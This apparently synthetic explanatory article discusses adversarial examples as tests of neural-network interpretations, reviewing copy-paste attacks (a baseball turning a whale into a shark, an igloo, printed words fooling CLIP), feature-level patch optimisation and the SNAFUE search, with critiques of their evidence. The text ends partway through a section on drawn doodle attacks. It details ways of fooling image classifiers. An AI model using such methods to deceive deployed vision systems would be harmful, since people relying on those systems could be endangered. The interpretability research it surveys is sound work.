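# Building adversarial examples as a test of whether a neural network has been understood

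## What does it mean to test an interpretation by building failures?

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples, such as naming the object in a photograph or continuing a text. Its designers choose the data and the training method, but they do not write the rules the trained network uses to reach its answers. Interpretability researchers try to work out those rules. They usually produce interpretations, which are claims about what a part of a network represents or computes, stated in terms a person can use, such as "this neuron detects dogs."

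Most interpretations of neural networks cannot be checked against a known answer. A researcher who reports finding a dog detector, for example, cannot look up whether the network really has one, and researchers have no agreed way to tell good interpretations from bad. One proposal, the failure-building test, is to use the interpretation to predict an input on which the network will go wrong, build that input, and check whether the network fails as predicted.

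### Inside a network

A network consists of layers of simple units, the neurons. Each neuron receives a list of numbers x₁, …, xₙ from the layer below and computes

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where f is a simple fixed function, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. The numbers w and b are the neuron's weights. Training sets them, and afterwards they are the same for every input. The result a is the neuron's activation, which differs from one input to the next. In an image classifier the bottom layer receives the pixels and the top layer produces a score for each possible label. The label with the highest score is the answer.

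Anyone with a copy of the network can print every weight and, for any input, every activation. But there may be billions of these numbers, and a single one means little by itself, so researchers look for larger units of description, such as features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as a curve or a quotation mark. A circuit is a small set of connected parts said to carry out one task, such as neurons for fur and for floppy ears that feed into a neuron for dogs.

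Features do not correspond one-to-one with neurons. One neuron may respond to both cats and cars, and a layer may represent more features than it has dimensions, so that they interfere with one another (superposition). *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 300 works on the insides of networks, warns that interpretations of neurons with several unrelated features are more likely to be wrong or incomplete, and that attackers can exploit such neurons.

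An adversarial example is an input chosen to make a network give an answer that a careful person would call wrong. The standard method is a gradient attack, which computes how the network's error changes with each pixel, then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error. This requires no interpretation of the network. The added pattern looks like noise to a person, and Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) observe in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* that it is hard to learn much about the network from it, beyond the fact that the attack works. They therefore used a computer to search for patches that fool a classifier and also show something a person can describe. The patches that made the classifier mistake bees for flies contained colourful balls, which suggested that the network associates a bee plus colourful balls with the label "fly".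 To test this interpretation, they pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a photograph of a bee, and the classifier's answer changed to "fly".

### The dog neuron

Suppose a researcher wants to know what one neuron in an image classifier does. A common technique, feature visualisation, starts from random pixels and adjusts them step by step to increase the neuron's activation. If the resulting picture looks like dogs, the researcher can hypothesise that the neuron detects dogs, but has not yet tested this. Räuker and colleagues call relying on the picture alone the weakest form of evaluation, because it treats a hypothesis as a conclusion.

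The researcher can then run photographs through the network and check whether the neuron responds more strongly to those with dogs. This tests a prediction that could fail. But even if the prediction holds, the neuron might be responding to fur or to the lawns where people photograph dogs, and the rest of the network might not use its activation.

A harder test is to hold the neuron's activation at zero, which is called ablation, and see what the network can no longer do. If the neuron is the network's dog detector, the network should stop recognising dogs, even in pictures unlike the training photographs, and do as well as before on everything else. If it still recognises dogs, which may be because other neurons do the same job, or if it also stops recognising cats, the claim is wrong or at least incomplete.

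The failure-building test checks the claim by using inputs chosen to make it fail. Suppose the researcher suspects that the neuron responds to shaggy texture rather than to dogs. Ordinary photographs do little to distinguish the two interpretations, because dogs and shaggy texture nearly always appear together. A photograph of a shaggy rug does distinguish them. If the neuron responds to texture and is strongly connected to the "dog" score, the network should label the rug a dog.

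The rug example also shows why researchers are more interested in predicting failures than successes. Any competent network would give the correct answer on an ordinary photograph, whatever goes on inside it, so predicting that answer does little to show that the researcher understands the network. A specific mistake on a specific odd input is unlikely unless the researcher's account is at least roughly true.

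### How an interpretation can convince and be false

Morcos and Leavitt (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, collected cases in which attractive methods misled the field. The best-known case is saliency maps, which are heat maps laid over a picture to mark the parts that mattered most for the network's answer. On a photograph of a cat, they might highlight the ears. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested a range of these methods by replacing all of a network's weights with random ones, and many of the methods still produced nearly identical maps. The maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no trained network. People find edges striking, so the maps looked like sensible explanations whether or not they had anything to do with the network. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues gave people such maps and asked them to predict a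 network's answers to questions about pictures, the maps did not help.

Single neurons have also misled people, because a neuron may respond to dogs and still be a poor guide to how the network recognises them. Radford and colleagues found a neuron that tracked sentiment in a network trained to predict text, but when Donnelly and Roegiest later removed it, the network could label sentiment almost as well as before. Morcos and Leavitt penalised networks during training for having neurons that respond mainly to one class of image. The networks largely managed without such neurons, and some performed better.

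More recently, *LLMs Explain't* (2026) examined the failure of two methods for explaining language models, both of which had looked plausible under standard tools. One relied on attention maps, which show how strongly the model draws on each word when it processes another. The maps still seemed to reflect linguistic structure after the researchers introduced perturbations. The other method, property inference, scored well even on random or corrupted features.

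The choice of data can also produce the illusion. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on what a science of AI would require, cite work on the language model BERT in which neurons seemed to encode simple concepts, partly because the researchers had inspected them on narrow datasets. An interpretation checked only on the data that suggested it has not really been tested. Biderman and colleagues propose changing the data so that the supposed mechanism stays intact while competing shortcuts break. They also want researchers to use interpretations to predict when a model will fail as well as when it will succeed.

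### Claims that can turn out wrong

As a remedy, Morcos and Leavitt propose making claims falsifiable, which means stating them so that some result would refute them. They illustrate this by improving one hypothesis in stages. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" (a DNN is a deep neural network) is too vague to refute. The claim that such neurons exist can be refuted, but confirming it explains little. A better hypothesis is that ablating these neurons will lower the network's accuracy.

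The test is strongest when the interpretation predicts how large the failure will be and a rival interpretation predicts something different. If single neurons matter, removing those that respond to curves should hurt accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective each neuron is. If the network relies more on combinations of neurons, removing the direction that represents curves across many neurons should hurt accuracy more than removing single neurons.

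None of these stages involves an adversarial example. A claim can take a serious risk without anybody trying to fool the network.

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) require an interpretation to be reproducible and predictive as well as falsifiable. It is reproducible if the method finds the same mechanism across runs and under small disturbances, and predictive if it specifies what will happen under conditions nobody has tried.

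Their main example is a system that translates English into Spanish. It renders "the doctor" as *el doctor*, the masculine form, in a sentence that gives no hint of the doctor's sex. Suppose that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man a doctor, and that researchers find a neuron whose activation determines the masculine *el*. The neuron might detect doctors, in which case the system is biased, or it might detect men, in which case it does nothing improper. Both interpretations fit every training sentence. Lee and colleagues point out that both can also count as reproducible, and that only their different predictions for unfamiliar sentences can decide between them. For example, if the neuron detects doctors, the system should wrongly use the masculine form for a woman who is a doctor. This is a simple case of testing an interpretation by building a failure, although Lee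 and colleagues present it as a way of evaluating models and do not mention attacks.

They also grade four families of methods against their three demands, and no family meets them all:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as a large dictionary of rarely active features | maybe | no | maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which must route their answers through concepts that experts chose | yes | maybe | no |
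| Attention maps | no | no | no |
| Probes, small classifiers that look for a given piece of information in the activations | maybe | yes | maybe |

### Where attacks stand among useful tests

Räuker and colleagues think a good test of an interpretation should require more than a correct prediction. It should measure whether the interpretation helps people do something useful with a network, and they give three kinds of examples.

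One way to test an interpretation is to work with the inputs, either by building adversarial examples or by searching for trojans, which are hidden triggers that somebody has deliberately planted. Another is to change the system and check that its behaviour shifts as predicted. Ablating the dog neuron is a simple case. In a more elaborate one, which Morcos and Leavitt single out for praise, Bau and colleagues found groups of neurons in image-generating networks that control whether windows or people appear in the picture. A third way is to replace all or part of the system with something simpler that a person has reverse-engineered from it, such as a short program. If the replacement behaves like the original, the description captured what mattered.

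Many interpretability methods only describe how a network treats the examples in some dataset, so they cannot reveal a failure that the dataset does not contain. Adversarial attacks can, and Räuker and colleagues think that synthesising adversarial examples may be a particularly general way to find failures nobody had thought of. Stephen Casper, a co-author of their survey and of the 2021 paper on feature-level adversaries, told the interviewer Daniel Filan (2023) that a model may pass its ordinary tests and still behave dangerously on very unusual inputs, and that interpretability is one of few approaches that might find this out in advance.

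### Evidence, necessity and sufficiency

People who favour the failure-building test can mean three different things by it.

The mildest claim is that a successful attack is evidence for the interpretation behind it. If I stands for "the interpretation is right" and A for "the attack built from it works", then A supports I whenever P(A | I) is greater than P(A | not I), and the ratio of the first to the second measures how strongly. If almost any bright object pasted beside a bee made the classifier answer "fly", the ratio would be close to one, and success with the traffic light would be very weak evidence. A failed attack is evidence against the interpretation, provided that the interpretation implied the attack would succeed.

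Räuker and colleagues describe designing adversarial examples as a rigorous way to demonstrate that an interpretability tool is useful, alongside editing and reverse-engineering. Showing that a tool is useful is a little different from showing that a claim about the network is true, since a tool can lead people to good attacks even when their explanation of the network is wrong. Räuker and colleagues also hold that an interpretation is valid only for the kind of data on which people have tested it. Success with bees and traffic lights therefore does not show that the same interpretation holds for elephants.

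A much stricter view is that an interpretation earns no credit unless someone uses it to build a failure. None of the works discussed so far asserts this. Casper and colleagues come close when they write that they ground the notion of interpretability in the ability to predict which combinations of natural features will make a model fail. Read as a definition, that would give no credit to an interpretation that predicts no failure. But the phrase describes the approach of one paper, and Casper and colleagues call their evaluation a proof of concept and announce another that uses planted trojans. Räuker and colleagues also set a requirement in their survey, holding that people can evaluate a technique only to the extent that it helps them make testable predictions. This is far weaker than a demand for attacks, because ablating the dog neuron tests a prediction too.

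Casper's remarks to Filan also count against the strict reading. He said he would never argue that basic understanding of networks is useless. He emphasises practical applications because powerful AI may arrive soon, because most interpretability work in AI safety already aims at basic understanding, and because practical use gives a clearer signal of progress. These are reasons for the field to build more attacks, but they don't show that an interpretation without one is false or empty. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives another reason to resist the strict reading. It argues that no single explanation of a network is the correct one, because describing a network, predicting its behaviour on new inputs and controlling it are different goals that raise different questions. A demand for attacks suits the goal of prediction much better than the goal of description.

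Finally, one may hold that exploiting a network is sufficient to show that one understands it. Casper came closest to this view in the same interview, where he said that a person who understands a network well enough to exploit it has understood it very well. The 2021 paper similarly argues that its attacks with pasted photographs show the method is useful, because they require a person to understand the network's mistake well enough to exploit it by hand.

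Both statements assume that understanding produced the exploit. A gradient attack requires no understanding of the network, so whether an exploit shows understanding depends on how the attacker found the input. Filan mentioned a case that falls in between. Researchers had trained a program to beat the best Go-playing systems. It was a poor player in general, but a decent human player could study its games and copy the winning strategy. Training found the attack without any interpretation to guide it. For Filan, the sign of understanding was that people could then carry out the attack themselves.

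Biderman and colleagues, writing about theories of how training shapes a model, argue that successful prediction and intervention are necessary signs of understanding but not sufficient ones. A researcher can predict a model's properties by fitting a curve to past training runs, or find a recipe that works by trying enough of them, without being able to explain either result. The same objection applies to attacks. Someone who pastes a thousand different objects into photographs of bees may well find a few that fool the classifier without learning why they do.

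## How does knowing what neurons respond to lead to copy-paste attacks?

A copy-paste attack inserts part of one natural photograph into another so that a classifier gives a wrong label unrelated to the pasted object. The attack tests an interpretation only when the researcher uses that interpretation to choose which object to paste and to predict the wrong label. Researchers developed this method on image classifiers between 2019 and 2022.

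### From a neuron to a pasted object

The researcher first works out what a neuron responds to, usually from the images that activate it most, and then finds out which labels the neuron favours. This is easiest in the last layer before the output, where the score of label c is a weighted sum of the activations:

s_c = w_c1·a₁ + w_c2·a₂ + … + w_cn·a_n + b_c.

If a pasted object raises the activation of neuron k by Δ and changes nothing else, the score of label c rises by w_ck·Δ, where w_ck is the weight from neuron k to label c. Label c overtakes the current answer d once (w_ck − w_dk)·Δ is greater than d's lead over c. The researcher can read both weights off the network without running it.

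The neurons useful for a copy-paste attack respond to two unlike things. If such a neuron raises the score for a label that fits only one of them, pasting the other into a picture should produce that label. A neuron that responds only to sharks and raises only the "shark" score can't be used this way, because "shark" is a reasonable answer to a picture with a shark pasted into it.

In practice, a pasted object also activates neurons other than the intended one, including some that favour the object's own label, and it covers part of the original picture. The researcher therefore has to try the attack and compare its effect with that of a different patch.

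### Baseballs and sharks

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, looked for such objects in InceptionV1, the classifier that won the 2014 contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They studied combinations of neurons instead of single ones. They ran a million photographs through the network and recorded a layer's activations, a list of numbers, at one random position in each. They arranged the lists on a flat map, with similar lists close together, and divided the map into a grid. For each cell they averaged the activations and used feature visualisation to draw a picture of the average, and the resulting grid of pictures is called an activation atlas.

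To estimate how much a cell raises a label's score, they multiplied the cell's activations by the rate at which the score changes with them. This is a linear approximation in the middle layers, where no weights connect directly to the labels.

The researchers could then compare two similar labels to see what distinguished them. When they compared "great white shark" with "grey whale", one picture on the shark side looked like a baseball, and the same activations also favoured the label "baseball". They inferred that the network used one detector for both the red stitching on a baseball and a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. They then pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, which Carter (2019) presented on Google's research blog as a test of this idea. The network's answer changed to "great white shark". When they enlarged the baseball, the answer became "baseball", presumably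 because the larger ball also activated everything else the network uses to recognise one.

Carter and colleagues found a similar attack by comparing "snorkel" with "scuba diver". The network seemed to recognise a diver's air tank partly with its detectors for steam locomotives. When they compared "frying pan" with "wok", they found noodles on the wok side and pasted noodles beside a frying pan. They suspected a different cause here, that the training photographs showed noodles in woks more often than in frying pans. The noodles also lowered the original label's score less than the other patches did. They explain this by noting that the noodle pictures lay nearer the middle of the comparison, where the two labels differ less. If they had stated this beforehand, it would have been the kind of prediction about the size of an effect that Morcos and Leavitt ask for.

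They also measured how often the attacks worked by trying sets of ten patches, each including one of the examples above, on 1,000 training photographs of the class under attack. The patches produced the intended label in about 40% of the photographs, or 50% when the researchers chose the best corner and size. OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* gives a success rate of 45% for the noodles and up to 93% for some attacks on detectors with two uses.

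Comparing two labels fixed the target in advance. As a control, Carter and colleagues pasted in patches of random noise to check that the attacks did more than hide the evidence for the original label. This control does not show whether a tennis ball would have worked as well as a baseball. A great white shark is also already fairly close to a grey whale, so a disturbance might change the answer to "great white shark" more easily than to "toaster".

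Carter and colleagues do not report how many comparisons and patches they examined before choosing these. They write that some comparisons yield no such patch, that some pictures in the atlas have no effect when used as patches, and that they tested only one network. Computer-optimised patches are far more reliable, but the researchers valued theirs because people had designed them from an understanding of the network.

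### Scoring an interpretation by overlap

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, replaced the researcher's judgement of pictures with a score. They examined the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a network they used to name scenes such as "corridor" and "swimming hole". They ran it on photographs in which people had marked the pixels that show any of 1,105 concepts, such as water, a house or the colour blue. They counted a neuron as active at a pixel if its activation there was among its highest 0.5%.

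Let M be the set of pixels where the neuron is active and C the set of pixels where a concept applies. The score is the intersection over union:

IoU = |M ∩ C| / |M ∪ C|.

The score is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they do not overlap. Suppose a neuron is active at 100 pixels, people have marked 150 pixels as water, and 50 pixels are in both sets. The union has 100 + 150 − 50 = 200 pixels, so the score is 50/200 = 0.25. Now suppose 80 of the water pixels are blue, and the neuron is active at only 5 of those. The formula "water AND NOT blue" covers 70 pixels and shares 45 with the neuron. It describes the neuron better than "water" alone, with a score of 45/(100 + 70 − 45) = 0.36.

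Mu and Andreas searched for such formulas by computer. The search starts from single concepts, joins them with AND, OR and NOT, and keeps the ten best formulas at each step. An earlier method, limited to single concepts, labelled one neuron "bullring" with a score of 0.05. A formula of ten concepts scored 0.17 and showed that the neuron responds to sports fields in general, except football fields.

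Even the improved scores are low, with the average over all neurons rising from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten. If a neuron and its formula cover equally many pixels, a score of 0.1 means that fewer than a fifth of the pixels covered by one are also covered by the other. The formulas therefore leave most of the neurons' behavior unexplained, and an attack based on one of them could easily have failed.

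Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts. One neuron that raised the score of "clean room" also responded to ice and igloos, so they pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, and the network's answer changed from "corridor" to "clean room". The neuron's weights had indicated this new label in advance. Another neuron, which contributed to "swimming hole", responded to water that was not blue. When they coloured the water blue, the answer changed to "grotto". The neuron's response to non-blue water gave a reason to expect a lower score for "swimming hole", but not to expect "grotto" in particular.

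Mu and Andreas tried the same pictures on three other networks trained on the same scenes. The blue water fooled many of them, which Mu and Andreas take as a sign of a bias in the training data. The igloo attack did not carry over in the same way, and they attribute it to a peculiarity of ResNet-18. The igloo attack is arguably better evidence for a claim about one particular neuron, because it probably depends on something specific to ResNet-18, while an attack that works on many networks might succeed whatever this neuron does.

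The method also works on text. Mu and Andreas examined a network that reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. One neuron responded to the word "nobody" in the second sentence. Its weight was 0.047 for "contradiction" and −0.117 for "follows", so its activation raised the score for "contradiction" and lowered the score for "follows". Given a first sentence about three women preparing a meal in a kitchen, the network correctly judged that "The ladies are cooking" follows. When Mu and Andreas changed the second sentence to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", which neither follows from the first nor contradicts it, the network answered "contradiction".

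In this network, the better a short formula described a neuron, the less accurate the network was when that neuron was active (a correlation of −0.60). Among the image neurons, better descriptions went with higher accuracy (a correlation of 0.31). Mu and Andreas explain that simple rules about words are too crude for the sentence task, so a neuron that follows one is probably relying on a chance pattern in the training data. A good description of such a neuron therefore provides most of the information needed to build an attack.

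They show several altered images and four altered sentence pairs, but they do not report how many attacks they tried, what share worked, or whether they pasted in other objects for comparison. They did vary the size and position of the pasted images. Pasting in the igloo worked quite reliably unless it was too small, but an attack meant to get a street classified as a "fire escape" was less reliable.

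### Descriptions in ordinary language

A formula can use only the concepts that people have labeled. Vertical rails were not among them, so for a ResNet-18 neuron that responded to vertical rails, the search returned "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape".

Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, avoided this limit with MILAN, a program that describes neurons in ordinary language. It takes the 15 images that activate a neuron most and marks the regions E where the neuron is active. It then looks for the description d that maximises

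log p(d | E) − log p(d).

The first term is high if a person would probably describe these regions as d. The second lowers the score of descriptions that people would give to almost any neuron, such as "objects". Hernandez and colleagues trained the program on about 60,000 descriptions that people wrote for 20,000 neurons.

To find a target, they looked for descriptions that combined very different words. One neuron's description mentioned both animals and vehicles, and its weights strongly influenced the labels "amphibian", "hermit crab" and "jeep". They took three photographs that contained neither animals nor vehicles and pasted in objects the description covered. When they pasted in a military vehicle, the network predicted "amphibian", which they present as an animal label unrelated to the vehicle.

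This example does not show that the network mixed up vehicles and animals. ImageNet's full name for the label is "amphibian, amphibious vehicle", and its photographs show vehicles that can travel on land and water, so the network confused one kind of vehicle with another. Hernandez and colleagues also attacked just one neuron with three photographs, and they report neither a success rate nor a control. They say only that the attacks provide some evidence that neurons of this kind make the network less robust.

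### Written words in place of objects

The most systematically measured attacks use text instead of pasted objects. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied CLIP, a system OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. They found neurons that responded both to a thing and to its written name. One responded to photographs of people dressed as Spider-Man, drawings of him and an image of the word "spider".

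If a neuron responds in the same way to a thing and to its name, writing the name should have much the same effect as showing the thing. Goh and colleagues tested this by putting false handwritten labels on common objects, and the labels often changed CLIP's answer. In the best-known case, CLIP classified an apple with "iPod" written on it as an iPod. Goh and colleagues call the handwritten labels a proof of concept and give no success rate for them.

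For a larger test they had a computer print a word at the same eight places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs that they had not used to fit the classifier. They counted an attack as successful if the intended label came first, and they did not count photographs that already had that label. In one photograph of a chihuahua, CLIP had given "Chihuahua" a probability of 17.5%, the highest of any label. With "pizza" printed over the picture, "pizza" received 83.7% and "Chihuahua" 1.5%. They report these rates for four attacks, each of which changed between 7% and 8.5% of the pixels:

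| Intended label | Printed text | How the researchers found the text | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| waste container | trash | from a neuron | 95.4% |
| great white shark | shark | by searching the label names | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | meow | from a neuron | 46.5% |
| piggy bank | dollar signs | from a neuron | 36.4% |

Goh and colleagues report no control with irrelevant text of the same size. The results partly make up for this, because different words led to different labels, each chosen beforehand. Text that merely covered up the original object would be very unlikely to make the model label 95% of photographs of all kinds as waste containers.

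It is hard to say how much studying neurons contributed to the attacks. Goh and colleagues found some of their words by looking for neurons that respond to particular text. The dollar signs came from a neuron that OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* calls the finance neuron, which also responds to piggy banks. They found the other words, including "shark" and "pizza", by trying short label names until some worked. "Shark" succeeded more often than two of the three texts that came from neurons, so the success rates do not show that studying neurons leads to stronger attacks. It did lead to less obvious attacks, such as "meow", which a search through label names would never have produced. Goh and colleagues do not report how many words they tried without success.

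The general idea may not have required studying single neurons either. In their notes on who did what, Goh and colleagues credit Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with first observing that the model was learning to read. Radford proposed the attacks after the team discovered that CLIP used text to classify images, which someone could have learned from its answers alone.

Hernandez and colleagues then used neuron descriptions to repair a failure of this kind. They trained a ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes and printed the correct label in the corner of half the training photographs. The network classified 69.9% of test photographs correctly without misleading text, but only 58.8% with a random label in the corner. MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 neurons examined.

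Removing 13 of these neurons raised accuracy on the misleading photographs by 4.9 percentage points. As a control, Hernandez and colleagues ranked all the neurons in the same way, ignoring the descriptions, and removed them in that order. Accuracy then rose by less than one point, so the descriptions had helped identify neurons that mattered for this failure. Part of the 4.9-point gain came from using misleading photographs to decide how many neurons to remove. When the number was chosen without those photographs, the gain was 3.1 points, less than a third of the accuracy lost to the misleading text.

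## What do adversarial patches made of recognisable objects reveal about a classifier?

The researchers who pasted baseballs and igloos into photographs first studied what parts of a network respond to, then used what they learned to build their attacks. In their 2021 paper, Casper and colleagues started with an attack instead. They had a computer optimise a picture to fool the classifier, described what the picture showed, and then tested that description with a second attack made only from natural photographs.

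The optimised pictures are feature-level adversaries, meaning a person can see and describe what fools the network. The idea comes from the ringlet butterfly, whose wings have eye-like spots that stun predators. The spots work on different predators and against different backgrounds, and a person can easily describe them.

An optimised patch that shows coloured balls may also contain a faint pattern that nobody notices, and that pattern, rather than the balls, may be what fools the network. A photograph of real balls is very unlikely to contain the same pattern. If pasting in the photograph causes the same mistake, the visible balls were probably responsible.

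### Drawing a patch with an image generator

Casper and colleagues used an image generator called BigGAN, a network that turns a list of numbers into a picture. Their attack adjusted the activations in a middle layer of the generator, rather than adjusting pixels as ordinary gradient attacks do, and the remaining layers turned those activations into a picture. Because the generator has learned to draw objects, the changes tend to appear as shapes, colours and textures that a person can recognise.

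The researchers tried three kinds of attack. In a patch attack, the generator draws a small square picture, and a program pastes it into a photograph. In a region attack, the generator draws the whole scene. The program replaces the activations in one square area of the generator's middle layer, and the later layers blend the change into the scene. A generalised patch starts as a region attack. The program compares the scene before and after the change and cuts out the 10% of pixels that changed most. It can then paste that shape into any photograph.

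One patch is supposed to work on many photographs, so the computer looks for the change δ to the generator's activations that minimises

average over x, t and l of { L[C(A(x, δ, t, l)), y] + R[A(x, δ, t, l)] }.

Here x is a source image, t is a random distortion such as blurring or rotation, and l is the place where the patch goes. A combines them with the patch into the finished picture, C is the classifier under attack, and y is the wrong label that the researchers want. L is the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to y. It falls from 4.6 to 0.05 as p rises from 1% to 95%. The computer cannot control x, t or l, so it has to find a patch that works for most values of them.

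R penalises patches that people would find hard to describe or that simply show the target. In its full form it is

R = λ₁·TV + λ₂·D + λ₃·H − λ₄·L[C′(patch), y],

where each λ sets the weight of a term:

- TV, the total variation, measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. It discourages noise.
- D comes from a discriminator, a network trained to tell real photographs from generated ones. It is large when the patch looks fake.
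- H is the entropy of the label probabilities that a second classifier, C′, gives to the patch on its own. It is small when C′ settles on one label, so it favours patches that look like one particular thing.
- The last term has a minus sign, so it favours patches that C′ does not recognise as the target.

An attack trained with the last three terms is "disguised". The disguise is meant to help people learn what might fool the network besides the target itself. For C′, the researchers used classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples, because these gave pictures that were easier to interpret.

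This formula involves no interpretation. The computer follows a gradient, as in any gradient attack, and people interpret the result only after the patch is finished.

### How reliable the patches are

Casper and colleagues attacked a ResNet50, a widely used ImageNet classifier, with patches that covered 1/16 of the image. They compared seven versions of the attack: the full method, five that left out some of its parts, and one that adjusted pixels directly without any disguise terms. For each version, they drew target labels at random until they had 250 disguised patches, and they averaged each patch's effect over 100 source images. The version that adjusted pixels directly was the least effective at fooling the network.

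The researchers also tried natural photographs of the target class, shrunk to the size of a patch. These produced a mean confidence in the target label of only 0.0024, compared with 0.001 for an even spread over ImageNet's 1,000 labels. The optimised patches therefore do more than place a small example of the target in the picture. But they drew the target labels at random, so most had little to do with the source image. The result is weak evidence about pairs such as bees and flies, which a classifier confuses more easily.

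The researchers counted a patch as disguised if the attacked network did not give it the target label when shown the patch alone, though a person might judge differently. One patch meant to produce the label "pufferfish" clearly depicts a crane, and the network labels it as one, but its colours and patterning also resemble a pufferfish. Shrinking the patch for the attack may hide the finer, crane-like details and leave the pufferfish-like ones. The researchers concede that the more a patch resembles its target, the less adversarial it arguably is.

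To test disguised patches in the physical world, they made 100 more, printed the ten that had worked best, and photographed each beside nine objects, including a banana and a backpack. The mean confidence in the target label across the 90 photographs was 0.312, more than half of what the patches had achieved on the computer. The standard deviation was 0.318, so the patches worked well in some photographs and hardly at all in others.

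Casper and colleagues take this robustness as a sign that interpretations based on the patches will generalise. It shows that the attacks do not depend on exact pixel values, but their table of earlier work includes patches optimised pixel by pixel that also survive printing. Robustness alone therefore cannot show that the recognisable objects are what fools the network.

### The bee and the traffic light

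Casper and colleagues chose a source class and a target class, trained patches to make the classifier label any image of the source class as the target, and searched the patches by eye for motifs that resembled natural objects. They dropped the disguise terms, so the patches could show parts of the target, and the researchers had to pick out motifs that did not.

The patch made by adjusting pixels so that the classifier would label bees as flies showed fine patterns but no coherent object. The colourful balls in the generator's patch led the researchers to try a traffic light, which has coloured circles but looks nothing like a fly. In their first example, the classifier labelled a photograph "bee" with 55% confidence. After they pasted in the traffic light, the label changed to "fly" with 97% confidence.

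This was a real test because the researchers had decided in advance which wrong label to aim for and had chosen the object from a description. But it does not isolate the effect of the coloured circles, because a traffic light is also dark and upright. The researchers do not report pasting in a traffic light with its lamps greyed out, or a bright object without circles.

Their choice of examples also makes the results look stronger than they were. They tested each attack on 50 images of the source class but show only the six in which confidence in the target rose most, and the average confidences they give are for those six. For most attacks, they allowed themselves to try up to ten natural patches. If any bright object had a one-in-ten chance of working, the chance that at least one of ten would work is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

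They also tried to turn traffic lights into flies, this time without the limit of ten. The optimised patches looked different from those for bees, which suggests that the method finds what matters for a particular kind of source image. The natural patches for this attack showed bees, and the researchers do not claim that the results were adversarial. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) later noted that these examples had failed to produce the intended label.

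In another of the attacks, a blue object made the classifier label Indian elephants as African elephants. Casper and colleagues used this case to compare their method with feature visualisation. They optimised six whole pictures to raise the score of each label and looked in them for the motifs that had worked in the attacks. The pictures for "African elephant" were no bluer than those for "Indian elephant", and the pictures for "fly" contained little that resembled a traffic light.

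Feature visualisation shows what is typical of a label. Indian and African elephants have most features in common, so their visualisations look much alike. An adversarial patch only has to move an image of an Indian elephant towards the African elephant label, and it may do so with something nobody would call typical of African elephants.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to feature visualisation, because the researchers already knew which motifs had worked and only checked whether the visualisations contained them, rather than having someone design attacks from the visualisations alone. Carter and colleagues had found their baseball with a form of feature visualisation that compared two labels, so such methods can also take the source class into account.

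### Replacing the designer with a search

Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell automated the step from the optimised patch to the natural photograph. They call their method SNAFUE, for Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for an image, in this case the activations in the last layer before the output. Applied to a ResNet18, the search has four steps:

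1. Train 30 patches that make images of the source class receive the target label, and keep the best ten.
2. Compute the embeddings of these patches and of 265,457 natural images.
3. Select the 300 natural images whose embeddings are most similar to those of the patches, leaving out any for which the network ranks the target among its ten likeliest labels.
4. Paste each of the 300 into 50 images of the source class, and keep the ten that raise confidence in the target most.

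The search found working natural patches for all nine successful copy-paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers that the researchers knew of. Three came from Carter and colleagues, three from Hernandez and colleagues, and three from the 2021 paper. In most cases the search found objects similar to those people had chosen, and it also found new ones.

Some of the new attacks probably reflect the training photographs. Pasting a cat beside an envelope made the network answer "carton", and adding young children to a picture of a tandem bicycle made it answer "tricycle". Other attacks seem to come from the way the network represents images. For example, adding red and orange cars led it to answer "fiddler crab".

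In a broader test, the researchers attacked each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes five times, each time targeting one of the five labels that the network most often confused with it. Of the 50,000 natural patches this produced, 6.9% worked on at least half of the source images. When the researchers cut patches from photographs of the target class and screened them in the same proportion, 10.4% worked.

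SNAFUE's patches thus did about two-thirds as well as pieces of the real target. Some patches showed nearly the same thing as the target, which makes this less impressive. For example, to make the classifier mistake hippopotamuses for Indian elephants, the search proposed pictures of African elephants. The researchers do not report how often randomly chosen natural images would have worked after the same screening, so it is unclear how much the embeddings contributed. They also appear to have measured success on the same 50 images per class they had used to select the patches, which would inflate the rates.

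The search did much worse when the two classes had little in common. The researchers paired ten kinds of clothing with ten traffic-related classes, such as "fire engine" and "traffic light". They chose these because clothing usually appears with people, and a car that overlooks a pedestrian is dangerous. The optimised patches usually fooled the network on more than half of the source images, but only one of the 1,000 natural patches did.

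The 265,457 images may not have included a suitable object, or the embeddings may have failed to pick one out. The optimised patches may also have worked through something that no natural object shares. In that case, a description of the objects visible in them would have been wrong, although the patches were very effective.

### Attacks that people can draw

Nara and Matsui (2023), in *Adversarial Doodles*, restricted the computer to attacks that a person can copy by hand. Their program draws one or three thin black curves on a photograph. Each is a Bézier curve, which four control points P₁ to P₄ determine:

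B(u) = (1 − u)³P₁ + 3u(1 − u)²P₂ + 3u²(1 − u)P₃ + u³P₄, with u running from 0 to 1.

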